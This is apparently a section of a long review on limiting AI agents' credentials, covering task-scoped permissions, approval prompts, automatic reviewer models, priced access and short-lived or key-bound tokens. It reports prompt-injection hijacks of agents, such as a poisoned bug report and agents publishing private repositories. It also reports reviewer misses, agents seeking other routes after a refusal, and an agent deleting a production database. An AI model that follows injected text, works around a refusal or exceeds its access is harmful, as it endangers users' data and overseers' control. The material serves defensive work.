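Fitting a credential closely to the task helps a great deal if someone sets the scope correctly. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) gave five small language models 128 tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and planted an attacker's instructions in the material they read. The test system tried each action a model chose with a broad credential and with credentials that covered only the task. Harmful actions went through in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases with the broad credential, depending on the model, and in none with the narrow ones. Because the actions were the same, chance variation in the models' choices can't explain the difference.

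The narrow credentials didn't make the models harder to hijack. The zero for harmful actions is also nearly true by definition, since the test counted an action as harmful only if it fell outside the task's scope. The researcher supplied the scope of every task. A company would have to do the same for each request unless software could do it.

### Predicting permissions from the task

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested such software on 600 written tasks at an invented company with six departments. The dataset has 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, and each task's label lists the fewest it needs. A language model generated the dataset, and an independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with the dataset's labels (0.967 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement).

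An agent gets a permission only if it passes three checks:

1. The role ceiling, a fixed list for each department, must include the permission.
2. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, must predict from the task's wording that the task needs it.
3. No prohibition rule may remove it. One rule takes away web requests when the agent can also read databases, except in the data and analytics department, whose work calls for both.

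The classifier is tiny by current standards, with 355 million parameters, and took about 14 minutes to train on one graphics processor. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

To measure the benefit, Noyan gives the four riskiest permissions 3 points each, the eight in the middle 2 points each and the three least risky 1 point each. An agent with all 15 permissions has 31 points, and the metric is the share of those points that the checks remove from the average task.

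| Checks applied | Points removed | Points left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31 | 0% |
| Role ceiling | 8.65 | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 26.15 | 4.85 | 84.4% |
| All three | 26.15 | 4.85 | 84.4% |

Few careful companies would give every agent all 15 permissions, so the comparison with no checks overstates the system's benefit. The role ceiling is closer to what companies do now, and the classifier removed 78.3% of the points that remained with that ceiling in place.

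A system that granted nothing would score 100% on this metric, but no task would get done. The permissions the agents kept are more informative. Of the 4.85 points left on the average task, only 0.53 came from permissions the task didn't need.

That is a close fit, but only between tasks and kinds of access. Permission to read a database doesn't specify which one, so in the running example it could cover the customer records as well as the staging data. Noyan found that this one permission accounted for 34% of the unneeded points, and recommends splitting it by how sensitive the data is.

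### Too much access or too little

The classifier can mistakenly over-grant, giving a task a permission it doesn't need, or under-grant, withholding one it needs. At Noyan's recommended setting, it under-granted 21% of tasks, and adding the role ceiling raised this to 23%.

Before running the experiment, Noyan committed to a standard for real use. The system had to leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and its precision, the share of granted permissions that were correct, had to average at least 0.90. No version met both conditions.

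The classifier attaches a confidence to each prediction, and the company can shift the balance between the two mistakes by choosing how much confidence a grant requires. The recommended minimums are 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for medium-risk ones and 0.4 for the least risky. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, with six examples in its instructions.

| Classifier and setting | Unneeded points per task | Tasks missing a needed permission | Precision |
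|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, strictest | 0.42 | 27% | 0.941 |
| Small classifier, recommended | 0.53 | 21% | 0.915 |
| Small classifier, loosest | 0.97 | 16% | 0.832 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 0.67 | 22% | 0.895 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, middle | 1.12 | 11% | 0.842 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 2.88 | 10% | 0.697 |

The stricter settings are more secure because an attacker can't use a permission the agent never received. But employees would notice missing permissions every day, and excess ones only when something went wrong. If a company gave its agents 1,000 tasks a day, the agents would stop or ask for more access on about 230 of them, so managers would have a strong reason to loosen the setting.

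Special rules for difficult permissions help a little. When Noyan replaced the classifier's prediction about outside email with a fixed list, under-grants fell from 21% to 18%. The remaining under-grants were spread over twelve permissions, so no single fix would remove most of them. A company could also have the classifier only log what it would have refused. No task would fail because of a refusal, but a hijacked agent would keep its access.

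On this evidence, P2 can come fairly close to being true if the company accepts that about a fifth of tasks will start with too little access. That share could easily be higher at a real company. The test had only 100 tasks, and they came from the same six departments as the training tasks, so the classifier may partly have learned what each department usually needs.

### When the task description is poisoned

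The classifier decides before the agent has read any logs or web pages, so instructions hidden there can't change the initial grant. The weak point is the task description. For example, a developer might give the agent a customer's bug report as its task. If an attacker has added a sentence to the report asking the agent to compare the fault with the customer table, the classifier may well decide that the task needs the database. Noyan writes that the classifier will "faithfully over-grant" here, but didn't measure how often, because all 600 tasks were legitimate.

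The role ceiling would still apply, though it leaves 22.35 of the 31 points. The prohibition rules would also apply, since they don't depend on the task's wording. They had no additional effect when the classifier worked, because it never let a forbidden pair through. Without the classifier, they cut the role ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and left the other three unchanged.

The rules also blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in the three departments where they had any effect. A role ceiling often includes both permissions in a forbidden pair, so the rules remove one even from tasks that would use only one of them. This happened in 56 of the 57 blocked tasks. Noyan proposes letting the agent start with both permissions and refusing the second only if the agent tries to use it after the first. That would avoid nearly all the false blocks, but Noyan hasn't tested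 it.

### Checking every call against the task

Two other systems also limit what the agent may do with each tool. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model turn the task into rules about tools and their arguments, such as a rule that allows chat messages to one named person. Ordinary software then checks each call and refuses any that the rules don't allow. As the agent learns more, the language model can propose new rules. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, checks whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones did not. Changes that only narrow the agent's access take effect at once, and the rest need approval.

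On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers try to hijack agents that handle email, banking and travel, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with a setting that approved every request for more access. Only 6% of the rule changes were such requests, so asking a person about each one might be practical. When someone reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. But the setup always allowed common read-only tools, so the test provides little evidence about limiting what a coding agent can read.

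*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, a system that aims to fit access exactly to the task. Each service works out from the task's text which calls to expect. If a user asks to pay a quarter of a $400 balance, the bank accepts a payment of $100 and refuses one of $101. In tests on 100 tasks, PAuth blocked all 634 calls that departed from the task. Twenty-nine of the original task wordings were too vague, so PAuth had to ask the user. Once the team had added the missing details, PAuth completed every task without interruption.

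The task "Repair the failing build" is vaguer than almost any payment instruction. Nobody knows which lines to change until the agent has found the fault, so PAuth would probably prompt the user often. It also relies on the user reading every task carefully before sending it, which is a lot to expect if the task includes a long bug report.

### Granting extra access for a limited time

Whatever permissions a company grants at the start, some tasks will turn out to need more. For example, an agent fixing a build may find that the fault is in a second repository. Shi and colleagues point out that genuine needs for more access and attacks reach the system in the same way, because both often start with something the agent has just read.

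Many companies already let employees request a stronger role for a limited time, which is called just-in-time elevation. The system grants the request, refuses it or sends it to an approver, depending on the role or how sensitive the resource is. An agent could use the same process to get write access to the second repository for an hour. Nobody would then need standing access to that repository, and the company would have a record of the request.

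The process works less well for agents than for people. An approver who takes ten minutes to answer lengthens a 40-minute repair by a quarter. Automatic approval avoids the delay, but it also approves an attacker's requests. Parkinson and colleagues add that approvals seldom take account of what access the agent already has or how often it has asked for more. A hijacked agent could therefore build up a dangerous combination of permissions through several small requests that each look harmless.

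### Asking the user

Coding agents more often ask the person who is using them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems, most of which ask about one command or call at a time. Codex asks less often because, according to OpenAI (2026), it works freely inside a sandbox and requests approval when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. The user can approve that one action, or all actions of that type until the session ends. The second option interrupts the user less but gives the agent broader permission.

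Asking the user can help because the user knows things that no rule contains, such as whether a colleague still needs the branch the agent is trying to delete. But people rarely say no. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

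Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment in the August report gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing these prompts in its own product. Even so, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue.

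Some prompts also give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

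Better prompts help people judge an agent's requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged requests that were often dangerous because of earlier steps. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copied raw invoice rows into a file and then asked to send the file to the auditor, an approved recipient.

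| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

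Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The extra benefit of stating the consequence could be due to chance, since there were only 20 volunteers in each group. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, so the study doesn't show whether the better prompts would still work by the fiftieth decision.

Letting users set rules in advance seems less promising. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people outside the software industry. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in a group that had set no rules and had to approve every action. Anthropic's figures give some reason to doubt that developers would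 write better rules. In June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed a general-purpose program such as Python, which can do almost anything.

People take some questions more seriously than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. A company can therefore expect more careful answers if it asks rarely, and about whole plans or large increases in access.

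### Automatic reviewers

Alternatively, a second language model can do the reviewing. Claude Code's version, auto mode, is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Routine reading and edits inside the project go ahead without review. For other actions, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the decision and keeps text planted in a log or web page from reaching the reviewer.

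The review has two stages. A quick filter flags anything doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check then clears most of those, so auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the user decides.

In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had let through. Having an average tester also check the commands would therefore have stopped almost no additional dangerous ones.

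Auto mode did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 cases where an agent had gone too far in trying to help, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the repository's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

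Clearer requests make these errors less likely. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) finds that automatic checkers separate authorized actions from unauthorized ones better when the request states its limits. A developer could write "fix the build in this repository and leave the databases alone". The checkers' errors still included 26 misses and 14 false blocks.

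Having a person or a model approve each action also doesn't change what the agent's credential allows. If the agent is using the developer's own token and the reviewer misses a command that deletes the customer records, the database will carry it out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents look for another route after a refusal. It is therefore safer to give the agent a narrow credential and have the reviewer decide whether to widen it than to give the agent a broad one and rely on the reviewer to catch every misuse.

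### Putting a price on access

Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme they named elastic least privilege, in which extra access has a price. In 2004, a scientific advisory group suggested a similar system for US intelligence staff, who would spend tokens to see documents and more tokens for riskier access. Later versions for companies ran into human problems, such as the temptation to use up a budget before it expired and the effort of weighing every price, which wouldn't tire an agent.

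The issuer enforces the scheme. Its settings in the worked example, which involves a user with 50 repositories, are as follows.

| Part | What it does | Setting in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Access the agent always has, at no cost | Reading the issues of two public repositories |
| Envelope | The most the agent can get without a change of policy | Reading and writing in all 50 repositories, and opening pull requests |
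| Ceiling | What the issuer refuses at any price | Deletion, administrative changes, and the combination of outsiders' text, sensitive data and a way to send data out |
| Lease | The longest the agent can keep an extra permission before renewing it | 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing |
| Budget | What the agent can spend on extra access | 600 units, refilling at 5 a minute |

The agent pays for every minute that it holds extra permissions, whether or not it uses them:

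cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each permission has a weight w, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The multiplier h starts at 1, and each earlier request adds 0.25 to it. This addition halves every 30 minutes.

The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. It equals 1 / (1 − p), where p is the share of the combination that the session already has. With one of the three dangerous properties, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three, s would be infinite, and the issuer refuses to grant the third.

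The agent sees how much of its budget each permission uses before it chooses a tool, and it can return a permission early to stop it from using more. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all extra access. If the agent requests access that is within the envelope but exceeds its remaining budget, the request goes to the owner.

### The worked build repair and attack

The following two cases come from Parkinson and colleagues' illustrative simulation, not from experiments with a real agent.

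In the first, an agent repairs a failing build in a public repository. The baseline includes public issues, so the session already counts as exposed to outsiders' text and s is 1.5. Writing to a public repository adds a way to send data out, which raises s to 3.

| Minutes | Extra access | Cost per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | Read the code | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| 46 to 52 | Read and write the code | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |
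| Whole repair | | | 93 |

An agent that took both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes would accumulate 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 240 in all. It would also hold write access for 20 minutes instead of 6. Most of the reduction comes from returning the permissions. If this second agent had returned both after 12 minutes, when the repair was done, it would have accumulated 144 units.

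The second case is the simulated attack described earlier, in which the issuer twice refuses to let a hijacked agent publish private code. While collecting that code, the agent asks to read one private repository a minute from minute 92, and the price rises from 3.5 units a minute for the first to 49.3 for eight together.

At minute 100, the agent doesn't have enough budget left to add a ninth repository. The issuer sends the owner one request, which grows to cover 22 private repositories, though the agent is in the middle of a task that should only summarize issues. Soon after minute 110, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories it had.

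The ceiling stopped the leak in this case, and would have done so without any prices. The budget only limited how much private code the agent could hold, and for how long. This protects secrets weakly, because the hijacked agent still had 11 to 18 minutes with each of eight repositories and could have copied a password from any of them in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues accept this, and say that access whose misuse can't be undone should be restricted by the ceiling or need approval for every use. A hijacked agent can also deliberately spend the whole budget, leaving none for legitimate work.

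Prices are more useful for ordinary repairs, because they give the agent a reason to request permissions late and return them early. A company could also use them to find errors in its baseline. The issuer suggests adding permissions that an agent leases repeatedly and removing those it never uses. An owner has to approve each addition, but an owner who approves every reasonable suggestion will end up with another role that keeps growing.

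All of this assumes that agents can reach the company's systems only through the issuer, because the issuer can't charge for a key that an agent finds elsewhere. It also assumes that agents respond to prices. Tests of privilege labels on ToolPrivBench suggest that some models would, at least partly, but those labels carried no budget. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing agents that see no prices, agents that are only told to use little access, agents that see prices, and agents that see prices and have an enforced budget. If seeing the prices is enough, a company could add them to its existing tools at little expense, but if only the enforced budget works, it would also need to build the issuer.

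## Credentials that expire

Leases with a budget need an issuer that keeps an account for every agent. An expiry time is much simpler, and most cloud systems already support one. It is the usual way to satisfy premise P3 in the argument for limited access, that access ends before anyone can misuse it. A 90-day token for a 40-minute repair clearly doesn't satisfy P3, but a one-hour token might, depending on how quickly a thief or a hijacked agent acts.

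### How an agent gets a short-lived credential

A program has to prove what it is before an issuer will give it a credential, and proving that seems to take a credential. Surapani and colleagues call this the "bootstrap paradox". Their solution is to give the program a starting identity that shows only what it is, and to have the issuer grant the authority to act separately, for a particular request. For the build repair, this could work as follows:

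1. The agent's program starts on a machine the company runs. The cloud platform gives the program a signed statement that it is the build-repair agent.
2. The program sends the issuer this statement, the developer's token and a request to read and write one repository for an hour.
3. The issuer verifies the signatures and checks whether company policy lets this agent have that access when it works for this developer.
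4. The issuer records the grant and returns a token with a scope and an expiry time.
5. The repository checks the token's scope and expiry time on every request. After an hour it refuses, even if everyone has forgotten about the repair.

The agent's starting identity should only let it request credentials from the issuer. If that identity also grants access to the production database, the agent has standing access there, and the one-hour token adds no protection.

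### Three systems and their limits

On AWS, a program can take on a role and receive temporary keys. The request can include a session policy, which can narrow the role's permissions for that session but can't widen them. In an example from AWS, an agent takes on a data role for one hour with a read-only session policy, so its keys can't delete anything even if the role allows it. A session can last from 15 minutes to 12 hours, depending on the role's settings, but no more than an hour if the program used one role to take on another.

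The program making the request chooses the session policy, so a hijacked agent that can make the request itself could leave the policy out and get everything the role allows. AWS points out that a developer using an off-the-shelf coding assistant such as Kiro or Claude Code can choose a role in a configuration file but can't make the assistant attach a session policy to its calls. The role itself therefore has to be narrow, and AWS suggests that the security team also cap what it can ever allow.

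An organization can install a GitHub App on its account to give a program its own identity. The program signs a request with the app's private key and receives an installation token, which expires after one hour. The request can list up to 500 repositories and specify fewer permissions than the app has, so the build agent can get a token for just the failing repository. If the request lists no repositories, the token covers every repository the installation can access. The private key doesn't expire, and anyone who copies it can keep requesting new tokens.

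HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores and issues secrets, can create database accounts on demand. Lynch and Panchal's *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets* describes a tool server that sends Vault a token naming both the user and the agent. Vault looks up the user's groups, picks the matching policy and creates an account with a new name and password. Vault deletes the account when it expires. The company can set the account's lifetime, which is otherwise 32 days by default.

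| | AWS role session | GitHub App installation token | Vault database account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 15 minutes to 12 hours | 1 hour | The company's choice, or 32 days by default |
| How the company narrows it | Session policy | Named repositories and permissions | Database permissions for each group |
| What stays valid afterwards | The identity that can take on the role | The app's private key | Vault's own account on the database |

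A short-lived credential can still grant more access than the task requires. In Lynch and Panchal's sample logs, a user called Bob asks the agent to "list all products", and Vault issues an account that can read and write, because Bob's group has that permission. In another of their samples, the agent requests only read access from the identity provider but receives a token that also allows writing and deleting and lasts about 85 minutes.

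### Expiry, rotation and revocation

Expiry ends a credential at a time the issuer set in advance. Rotation replaces a secret with a new one, so the old secret stops working but the agent's access continues. Revocation ends a credential before it expires, when a person or monitoring software cancels it.

Vault can also keep one database account and rotate its password periodically, instead of creating an account for each request. This reduces the load on the database from new accounts and connections, and agents depend less on Vault being available. But Lynch and Panchal warn that several sessions may then share the same login, which makes it harder to tell who did what.

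Revocation is hard to do quickly because, as with delegated tokens, a revoked token keeps working at any service that hasn't been notified. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the trade-off. Checking with the issuer every time slows each request. If tokens last only about five minutes, the issuer can revoke access by refusing the next renewal, but agents have to stop and renew every few minutes. The issuer can also send a notice to every service through the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, a standard described in *AI Identity* (2026), but this helps only with services that subscribe.

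Very short lifetimes also make the issuer a single point of failure. If every agent has a five-minute token and the issuer goes down for ten minutes, all of them stop.

Work that an agent started with a credential may continue after the credential expires or is revoked. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that puts a job in another system's queue. The company cancels the task and revokes the agent's token, and the agent's program exits, but the job still runs because the queue had already accepted it. In a small set of simulated runs, a scheduled action went through in three runs that relied on cancelling the task or cutting off the agent's authority. It was blocked in four runs where the receiving system also refused old work.

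Expiry does not undo what an agent set up while its credential was valid. A build agent with a one-hour credential could schedule a job to run every night, or create a new access key that never expires. A company that issues short-lived credentials should withhold permission to create long-lived ones, and check for scheduled jobs the agent leaves behind.

### What an expiry time protects against

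A rough way to compare two credentials is to multiply the number of repositories by the number of hours. The senior developer's token covers 50 repositories for 90 days:

50 × 90 × 24 = 108,000 repository-hours

A token for one repository that lasts one hour gives 1 repository-hour of access, compared with 108,000 for a token that covers 50 repositories for 90 days. The narrower scope reduces access by a factor of 50 and the shorter lifetime by a factor of 2,160. Repository-hours measure opportunity rather than harm, so the larger factor doesn't mean that the shorter lifetime prevents more damage. If an attacker uses the token within a minute of getting it, only the narrower scope limits the damage.

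A second calculation accounts for the thief's speed. Suppose a token lasts for time T, a thief steals it at a random moment in that period, and the misuse takes time t, which is shorter than T. The token expires before the thief finishes only if the theft happens in the last t of its life, which has probability t/T.

The PocketOS agent deleted the production database in about nine seconds. If a nine-second misuse starts at a random moment in a one-hour token's life, the chance that the token expires before the misuse finishes is 9/3,600, or 0.25%. A thief who waits a day to use the same token always fails, because it has expired by then.

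P3 still fails with a shorter lifetime. To stop even half of all nine-second attacks, a token would have to expire after 18 seconds, and an agent could hardly get any work done with it. Assuming that an attack starts at a random moment in the token's lifetime also favors P3, because a hijacked agent can wait for a fresh token, or request one, and then use it for the whole hour.

P3 is false as stated, but a weaker version is true: access ends before anyone can misuse an old copy of a credential. The benefit depends on how often old copies cause problems.

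### Old secrets that still work

Leaked credentials often keep working for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of the working secrets the company found in public GitHub code in 2022 still worked in January 2026. For secrets found in 2025, the share was 77%. According to GitGuardian, teams leave leaked secrets unchanged because they fear that changing them will break something in production.

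Developers now also leak credentials through the setup files for tool servers. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, of which 2,117 still worked. It partly blames popular setup guides that tell developers to paste a key directly into the file. About 32% of the internal repositories it examined contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. A coding agent with access to a company's repositories can read those secrets.

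GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets, so it benefits when the problem looks large. It acknowledges that some working secrets aren't dangerous because they give access to nothing of value.

Academic researchers have found much the same on websites. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) scanned about 10 million sites for credentials to 14 services, such as AWS, GitHub and Stripe. They confirmed that 1,748 credentials worked, and these had been public for 12 months on average. One GitHub token gave access to 3,496 repositories.

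The researchers then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, the number of credentials still visible on the sites had halved, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. Deleting a key from a web page doesn't disable it, and copies remain in caches and archives. After almost six months, 660 of the 1,175 credentials that worked at the start still did.

These owners had received a warning. Without one, a leak can last much longer. KrebsOnSecurity's *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (2026) reports that a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept dozens of the agency's credentials in a public GitHub repository for almost six months before a journalist raised the alarm. The median time to deal with a secret leaked on GitHub was 94 days in Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, according to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

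A one-hour token would have been useless to anyone who found it after the first hour, even if its owner never read the email. This is the best argument for expiry, because revocation depends on people noticing a leak and then doing something tedious and slightly risky, and the evidence shows that they often fail to do so.

### How quickly thieves act

CyberDesserts planted working AWS keys as bait on a server that looked like part of a company's AI systems, then timed how long it took for someone to use them (*Compromised in 90 seconds*, 2026). In six cases, someone used a key between about 30 and 105 seconds after reading it, and in a seventh it took 37 minutes. The thieves had clearly automated the work, because one machine often read the key and another used it.

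Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test in which the company put a key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories, then made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours. The first use of a key came after 6 minutes, and most first visits to a repository came at around 8 minutes. Nobody outside the company reached the repositories that were public for only a minute.

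Both experiments are small, with CyberDesserts observing only seven thefts in five days. Codatus also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it is developing a paid service that will warn customers when a repository becomes public. Of the 139 outside uses that Codatus recorded, 134 only checked that a key worked, which is harmless in itself, and the other five went on to list what was in the account. The times therefore show how soon a thief can start using a key but don't establish how soon damage can follow.

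The table applies t/T to these times, with t as the whole delay from theft to use.

| Delay before the thief succeeds | Chance that a 5-minute token expires first | 1-hour token | 90-day token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 3% | 0.25% | Almost 0 |
| 90 seconds | 30% | 2.5% | Almost 0 |
| 8 minutes | 100% | 13% | Less than 0.01% |
| 37 minutes | 100% | 62% | 0.03% |
| 1 day | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |

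A one-hour token does little against thieves who use it right away, but it protects well against slower ones, who also appeared in the experiments. In the Codatus experiment, one operation kept rechecking the keys for a day. In the CyberDesserts experiment, someone was still trying a key at least 17 hours after the researchers had taken the server down. All of those later attempts would have failed with one-hour tokens.

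The experiments also show that revocation can be too slow. GitHub automatically reported the leaked keys to AWS, which removed their most dangerous permissions, but the process took between 4.5 and 9 hours. A one-hour token would have expired long before then. A company watching its own logs wouldn't have caught the fast thieves in time either, because AWS's activity log usually delivers records 5 to 15 minutes after the event, according to CyberDesserts.

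An attacker who moves quickly may not need the original credential for long. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on an AWS customer that began with stolen credentials. *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the attacker took over 19 AWS identities. By then, the first credential's expiry would hardly have mattered, but a narrower scope might have prevented the attacker from reaching the other identities.

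### "Impossible" or "tedious"

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (May 2026) introduced a security guide for companies that use agents. "Zero trust" means verifying every request and assuming that attackers are already inside. The guide proposes testing any security measure with the question "does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" (quoted in Hardt, *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, 2026).

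Many security measures work by wearing attackers down, for example by limiting how often someone can try a password or by putting a service at an unusual address. An AI system attacking on someone's behalf doesn't get bored and can keep trying with little effort. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) makes the same argument and lists expiring tokens among the measures that hold up even against an attacker with "unlimited patience".

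Hardt accepts the test but thinks short-lived bearer tokens fail it. A token that expires in an hour still works for anyone who holds it during that hour. A shorter lifetime makes an attack harder but still leaves a token to steal, so by Anthropic's own standard it is merely tedious for the attacker. Hardt helped write the 2012 standard for bearer tokens, which gives the criticism some weight, but Hardt is also promoting AAuth, a newer protocol that doesn't use them.

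Anthropic and Hardt have different attackers in mind. Anthropic is right about patient attackers, who can't use a token once it has expired, and Hardt is right about quick ones. A one-hour limit barely hinders a thief who needs nine seconds, so "tedious", if anything, overstates the obstacle.

The test is also stricter than most companies need. Attackers have budgets, even when they use AI, so if one company's stolen credentials become useless after an hour, thieves may turn to a company whose keys last for years. That benefits the first company, even though it isn't the guarantee that P3 requires.

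Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) explains that Anthropic's guide treats short-lived tokens as the minimum. At the next level, both sides of a connection prove their identity with certificates, and at the highest level the agent's identity is held in a security chip. Hardt objects that the guide reserves credentials that can't be copied for the highest level, and doesn't identify the bearer token as the remaining flaw at every level below it.

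### Tokens that need a key

Hardt's alternative is to make a stolen token useless on its own. The agent's program creates a pair of matching keys, one private and one public. The issuer writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the program sends the token and a fresh signature made with the private key. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint and refuses the request if they don't match.

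A token bound to a private key is useless without that key. If the key is in a security chip that never releases it, even someone who copies every file on the machine can't use the token elsewhere. *AI Identity* argues that this protection matters more for agents than for people, because an agent's token usually lasts longer than a person's session and passes through more tool servers and sub-agents. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* also calls for credentials that expire with the task and work only for the agent that received them.

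Signing requests doesn't by itself prevent the use of stolen credentials. Programs already sign their requests to AWS, but usually with a secret key they can read as text. Anyone who copies that key and the rest of the temporary credentials can sign requests too.

Bound tokens would have helped in the Adversa AI test, where Copilot sent a secrets file to an attacker. If the file had contained only tokens bound to a key in the laptop's security chip, the attacker could not have used them. They would not have helped in the Invariant Labs demonstration, where the agent itself read the private repositories and published what it found. The agent was the rightful holder of the token, so its requests would have carried valid signatures.

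Malicious software on the developer's machine can't copy the key out of the chip, but it may be able to have the chip sign requests for as long as it is running there. The attacker therefore has to maintain access to the machine, which is riskier for the attacker and easier for the company to stop than the use of a stolen key elsewhere.

Binding also needs support from the service that accepts the credential. A GitHub installation token is a bearer token, and the password of a Vault database account is effectively one too. The company can't bind either one by itself, but it can put a proxy in front of the service so that the agent never holds the credential.

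Hardt's second proposal deals with speed more directly by authorizing specific actions. An agent might get permission to pay one supplier up to $3,000, once, before Friday. The deadline does little against a hijacked agent, but the limits on the amount and number of payments hold however fast it acts. For the build agent, the equivalent might be permission to propose one change to one repository.

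### Tasks that outlast the token

An agent can finish a 40-minute repair before a one-hour token expires, but upgrading a library in 30 repositories might take it 30 hours. For the longer job, the company could issue a token that lasts the whole time, which gives a thief more time to use it, or have the agent's program renew a one-hour token automatically.

Even when tokens renew automatically, expiry protects against old copies, since a token stolen on Monday is useless on Tuesday. It doesn't protect against a hijacked agent, which can get a new token every hour. If the issuer renews access whenever the program requests it, the agent effectively has standing access, and a stuck or forgotten agent could keep it for months. A thief who steals whatever the program uses to renew, such as a GitHub App's private key, can keep getting new tokens too.

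Renewal is more useful if the issuer makes a new decision each time. It can check that the task is still open, that the developer is still allowed to request it, and that the agent still needs the same repositories. In the upgrade, a token for all 30 repositories, renewed for 30 hours, gives the agent 900 repository-hours of access. If each hourly token covers only the repository the agent is working on, the total is 30. The issuer should take the next repository from the list the developer approved at the start rather than let the agent choose, because a hijacked agent would ask for the most valuable one.

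The company also needs to limit a credential's total lifetime, including renewals. The Vault configuration that Lynch and Panchal recommend gives each token both an ordinary lifetime and a maximum that renewals can't exceed. But a program that reaches the maximum may be able to log in again with its starting identity and get a new token with a new maximum. To have any effect, the limit has to apply to the whole task, so that a new login doesn't reset it.

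When a task reaches its time limit, someone has to decide whether it should continue. A developer who is asked only every eight hours or so might think about the answer, whereas Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts. But a 30-hour task runs through at least one night, and if the limit falls at two in the morning, the agent either waits until someone wakes up or continues without an answer.

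For most software work, waiting is the better choice, because delaying an upgrade does little harm. But the agent needs the expiry time for its access so it can save its work and avoid starting a change it can't finish. If its account disappears halfway through converting a database, the database may be in worse shape than before the agent started.

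## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

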